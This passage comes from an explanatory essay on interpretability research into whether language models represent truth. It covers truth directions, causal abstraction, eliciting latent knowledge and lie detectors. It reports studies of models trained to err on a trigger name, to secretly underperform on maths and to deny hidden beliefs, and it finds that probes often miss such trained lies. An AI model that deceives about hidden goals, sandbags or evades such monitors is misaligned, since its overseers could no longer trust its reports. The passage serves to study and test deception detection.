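where v₁ to v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1. Yu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements. They then used gradient descent to find vectors that met three goals: adding the vector should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, erasing it should make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither should alter its replies to unrelated instructions.

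To test a cone, they drew 64 random vectors from it and measured the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that truth occupies at least five dimensions in the two larger models. In Gemma-2-9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the other axes had cosines around 10⁻⁹. They interpret these other axes as further structure that the difference of means misses. But their cosines are far smaller than chance would produce, even in a high-dimensional space, so the method probably forced these axes to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

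These effects are far larger than those in the previous experiments, probably because Yu and colleagues trained the vectors to produce them. A vector that pushed the model from "No" to "Yes" would meet the first goal, and erasing it could meet the second. Such a vector would have to affect more than one word, since models free to use any word sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", but it might still represent agreement rather than truth. The unrelated instructions, such as requests for summaries, would rarely reveal this. Yu and colleagues have not identified what the separate axes represent.

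### Matching a network to an algorithm

One way to distinguish truth from agreement is to state what role truth is supposed to play and test for that role. In the theory of causal abstraction, a simple causal model correctly describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes such a model and network as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

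Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network and H is the simpler model. L_i is the network after intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the simpler model, and τ translates the network's states into the simpler model's variables. A variable needn't correspond to a single unit. In one of their examples, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The variable "x₁ equals x₂" corresponds to the two units having the same value, which happens only when both are 0.

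For truth, the simpler model might have two variables, T and Q. T is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Q is 1 if the user asks whether the statement is true and 0 if the user asks whether it is false. The answer is "Yes" when T and Q are equal. An interchange intervention sets T to the value it has for another input.

| Input | T | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Lima is in Ghana? | 0 | 1 | No |
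| Is it false that Paris is in France? | 1 | 0 | No |
| The first question, with T taken from the second | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The model should answer "No" to both original questions. If a researcher then copies a direction from the second question to the first, the answer to the first should stay "No" if the direction carries only agreement and change to "Yes" if it carries T.

To find where a network stores such a variable, researchers often use distributed alignment search. It learns a matrix P, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces the first activation x_b with

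x_b + PPᵀ(x_s − x_b).

This copies only the part of x_s that lies along the columns of P. Training adjusts P until the network's answers match the simpler model's predictions as often as possible. When Cho and colleagues applied this method to correct and incorrect answers in five models, it worked best with one to five dimensions. They point out that steering and erasure can't set this kind of limit on the number of dimensions.

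### Maps that fit anything

Philosophers noticed a weakness in the condition long before language models existed. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's states. Geiger and colleagues recount that critics replied with "triviality arguments", which implied that such a mapping is far too easy to find.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations and rearrange them to fit whatever algorithm the researcher has in mind, so the map performs the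 computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

They confirmed this on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to finish sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. With non-linear maps, interventions on these models matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the constructions in the proof. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and some apparently store some of it in other ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the restriction they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Their results suggest a partial answer, since simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. How complex a map must be to achieve that match may therefore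 be evidence of what the network has learned.

Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to decide which maps are acceptable. On this view, a researcher should fix the map and then test whether it predicts the effects of interventions on new kinds of input. This seems the better reply, since we have no reason to expect correct predictions on new kinds of input from a map that only relabels the inputs it was fitted to. The map needs the same off-distribution testing as an ordinary probe.

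### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Even a linear map can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes an illusion that can arise in a network with three hidden units. In a numerical version of their example, the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit, h₁, copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third, h₃, copies the input and determines the output.

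| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1, patched from input 1 along (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) reverses the output, just as patching the third unit does. This works because the first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which the network otherwise never uses. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching again. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0). The two inputs don't differ along this direction, so the effect disappears, which shows that the first result was an illusion.

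Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real representation can also have a part that later layers ignore, so an intervention isn't misleading just because such a part is present. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that orthogonality and ignored parts don't determine whether an intervention is misleading, but argue that combining two causally unrelated directions is misleading regardless. They had a small language model, Pythia-1B, process phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and looked for a feature that makes the verb singular after a man and plural after a woman. English has no such rule, but they found a feature that controlled the verb this way, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The feature combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated one that changes the verb.

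The same thing happened with a much more plausible feature. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the carried one. Changing the model's activity in a two-dimensional subspace could remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet erasing the subspace only reduced accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the subspace was evidently not essential to addition.

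A truth direction could have the same defect if it combined information about truth that the model doesn't use with a separate tendency to answer "Yes". The difference of means is less prone to this because it has no component along any direction in which true and false statements have the same average. Truth cones and distributed alignment search are more prone to it because they select directions for their effect on the output.

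In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a learned intervention with that of patching the whole activation. On one published benchmark, the typical effect of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation changes the output by 1 and patching one part changes it by 3, patching the rest must therefore change it by about −2. When they trained the method to match the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. A very large effect is therefore no reason to think that a researcher has isolated truth especially well.

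### Use without truth

Even if a direction passes all these checks and the model relies on it, it could stand for something other than truth. In the example about Lima and Paris, T could equally mean "people commonly assert this", because people often say that Paris is in France and hardly ever say that Lima is in Ghana. With either meaning, the simpler model would make the same prediction for every intervention on these two questions.

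The predictions differ only if the copied value comes from a statement whose truth and popularity differ, such as "Goldfish can remember things for months", which is true but not widely believed. Copying that value into the question about Lima should change the answer to "Yes" if T is truth, but leave it at "No" if T is popularity. The answer would also stay "No" if the model classified the goldfish statement as false, so the researcher should use only statements that the model classifies correctly.

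Marks and Tegmark found that a direction based on likelihood rather than truth could still change LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts on whether statements were true. The direction, in the last row of their table, comes from text that made no factual claims and ended with either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Yet adding the difference of means from the same text moved the model 70 per cent of the way towards accepting false statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because true statements in the Spanish data also tended to be probable, with a correlation of 0.95.

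## Checking a truth reading when the answer is unknown

A truth direction would be most useful for questions that people can't answer, such as whether a long program contains a subtle security flaw. But nobody has the answers needed to check its scores on those questions.

### Two reporters with the same record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that footage, the model may have to represent the theft. The problem is how to train a "reporter", a component that takes the model's activations and answers questions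 such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter.

People supply the answers for training, so they can only use situations they understand. Two different reporters could answer correctly in all of them. The "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the diamond, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

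Suppose people can answer 1,000 easy questions, and both reporters get all of them right. On 1,000 hard questions, the reporters differ 5 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume the model itself is right about everything.

| Reporter | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Hard questions on which it agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |

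Both reporters would answer every easy question correctly, so a perfect score on those questions is no evidence of which one training has produced. Hard questions would help, because the reporters disagree on about 5 per cent of them. The chance that n hard questions include none of these disagreements is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. But this test needs correct answers. If people label the 59 questions according to their own beliefs, the human simulator gets a perfect score and the direct translator appears to make about three mistakes.

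Predictable errors in the easy labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 easy questions in a predictable way, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others.

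Fitting a linear probe doesn't meet that last condition, because it favours properties that are prominent in one layer and lie along a direction. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a probe that reads truth. But fitting won't necessarily favour truth. Language models learn by predicting what people write, so what people would believe may be at least as prominent as what is true.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. It compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator would give the same answers in both because it relies on the footage. The proposal would exclude the simplest simulators, but a reporter could also pass by responding to an irrelevant difference between the worlds, such as whether the vault's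 lights are on a different circuit.

### Models trained to err on cue

To test probes on this problem, researchers need a model that outputs falsehoods on questions they can already answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 by fine-tuning eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. The fine-tuned models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, they accepted the result of an addition only if its first digit was one too high, and said a city was a regional capital if it was the region's largest city.

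In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the result as

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor (0.53 on average) comes from a probe fitted to Bob's answers and the ceiling (0.87) from a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. When the questions didn't also become harder, it recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

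These results depended on the layer, since probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on questions like those used to fit it. They could apply this rule without knowing the answers to hard questions, but they chose it partly because middle layers had transferred better in tests with known answers. Jayabahu's later results across Gemma's layers support this choice.

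The experiment is good evidence that a probe can track something other than the model's output, but it doesn't test for a human simulator. Mallen and colleagues knew the answers to even the hardest questions, so a probe for what a well-informed person would say would have scored just as well as a probe for truth.

### Labels for a model's beliefs

When a probe gives a false statement a high score, either the direction doesn't measure truth or the model is mistaken about the statement. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels of what a model believes are hard to obtain. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief for some purpose, but they think much of the difficulty remains in detecting only statements the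 model believes to be false.

A model that gives a false answer may not believe the answer is false. If it was trained to answer wrongly after a trigger, it may have learned only to produce certain words, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The same doubt applies to the Bob models. A probe can recover the correct answers from their activations, but it would be circular to use the probe to establish what the models believe and then use that belief to validate the probe.

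Role-play causes a similar problem. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model assured the President that all the documents were safe, but also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. An existing benchmark would label the reply dishonest.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, when that claim was in its system prompt. They think Gemini may have accepted it. If so, "I am Qwen" was sincere, but a researcher who inferred Gemini's belief from its answer without the prompt would label the statement a lie.

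We can often work out people's beliefs from their choices. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone chooses between getting a dollar if P is true and getting a dollar if Q is true, and their choice shows which they consider more likely. This works because we know that people want money. But Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and that a chatbot's only actions are further statements.

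They consider several ways round these problems. One is to label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. They accept this method for current models, but it counts any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so a detector that only recognises written plans could get a perfect score. Another is to train a belief into a model and check that the belief affects more than the model's assertions. For instance, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to reply as though the user were a woman, or a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender.

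### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026) combined these two approaches. The researchers looked at seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman or deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. The models mention the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it when asked, and the researchers kept only denials where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

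The models had learned from examples that included written reasoning, so they might have been repeating it by rote. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave some of them unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter. For example, a model that takes the user to be a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with *allée* instead of *allé*. The Qwen 3.5 versions of the gender models applied the belief 60 per cent of the time, and the Qwen 3.6 versions 78 per cent. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths questions. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the earlier model to treat the user as a woman, but in the same kind of test it assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time.

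For comparison, Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie about trivia they knew. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The table shows how three of the detectors did on these prompted lies and on the lies of the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance.

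| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to factual statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

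The probe fitted to factual statements still scored lies higher than honest replies fairly often, but its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance. Much of its failure therefore came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. Choosing a better cut-off would require labelled lies from the model under test.

Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the decline. A perfect detector's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.65 if 70 per cent of the supposed lies were sincere, but the checks on the models' beliefs make that many errors seem unlikely. The training may have affected the "Did you lie?" probe, whose balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the gender behaviour. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompt, so they may not work on this kind of lie.

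Another language model that was given the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible there. They acknowledge that their method is circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore excludes lies that nobody can detect in any setting. This makes the probes' results more worrying, because another method could find the lies they missed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

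*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) fits probes to a much larger and more varied collection of 163,016 transcripts and tests the probes on the seven models built from Qwen 3.6 27B. For these models, it too keeps only lies whose written reasoning shows the hidden goal, so we can't tell from this test how well the probes would detect lies that a model doesn't plan in writing.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

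**Transfer from easy to hard questions** is the most obvious substitute, and Mallen and colleagues' results are encouraging. But a direction can pass this test by tracking what the best-informed people would say instead of what is true. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system trained on code that an engineer has labelled correct or incorrect without mistakes. If new code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, it is incorrect, but the engineer would call it correct. The training labels don't determine whether the system learns to predict correctness or the engineer's judgement. Researchers can imitate this by fitting a probe to novices' labels and having experts grade it. If the probe agrees with the experts where the novices are wrong, it hasn't learned what novices believe, but it may have learned what experts believe.

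**Logical consistency** can be checked without knowing any answers, but any coherent mistake passes the check. Someone deceived by the hacked camera believes that the diamond is in the vault, that the camera works and that nobody has broken in, and these beliefs are consistent with each other. Contrast-consistent search, which uses the logic of "yes" and "no" to look for truth, also did poorly in Mallen and colleagues' experiment. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, but only 15 per cent when fitted to all the questions, although its main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

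**Agreement between independently built probes** doesn't rule out a shared confound. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier research and found that every one failed at least one of their three tests for confounds. Many of the probes strongly tracked properties such as compliance or likelihood, so several could agree on a reply and all be wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different errors. Fitting one probe to programs labelled by running them and another to historical claims labelled by people would make the two less likely to share a labelling error, although both could still track the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing.

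**Later verification** means recording a probe's scores on open questions and comparing them with the facts once someone has discovered them. If the direct translator and the human simulator differ on 5 per cent of such questions, about ten out of 200 will show which reporter is right. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as an example of a hidden fact that became observable. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. A probe that gave "Humans have 48 chromosomes" a low score in 1955 would also have looked wrong at the time but been confirmed a year later.

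This method can pass a direction that tracks what people will eventually accept rather than what is true. If the guards check on the diamond through the same hacked camera, the human simulator passes again. Friedl and colleagues also doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable, and a probe could be right about the questions that people eventually settle but wrong about the rest. A wrong reading doesn't prove that the probe is faulty either, because the probe may have accurately detected a mistaken belief in the model. To tell the two apart, the researcher would again need to know what the model believed.
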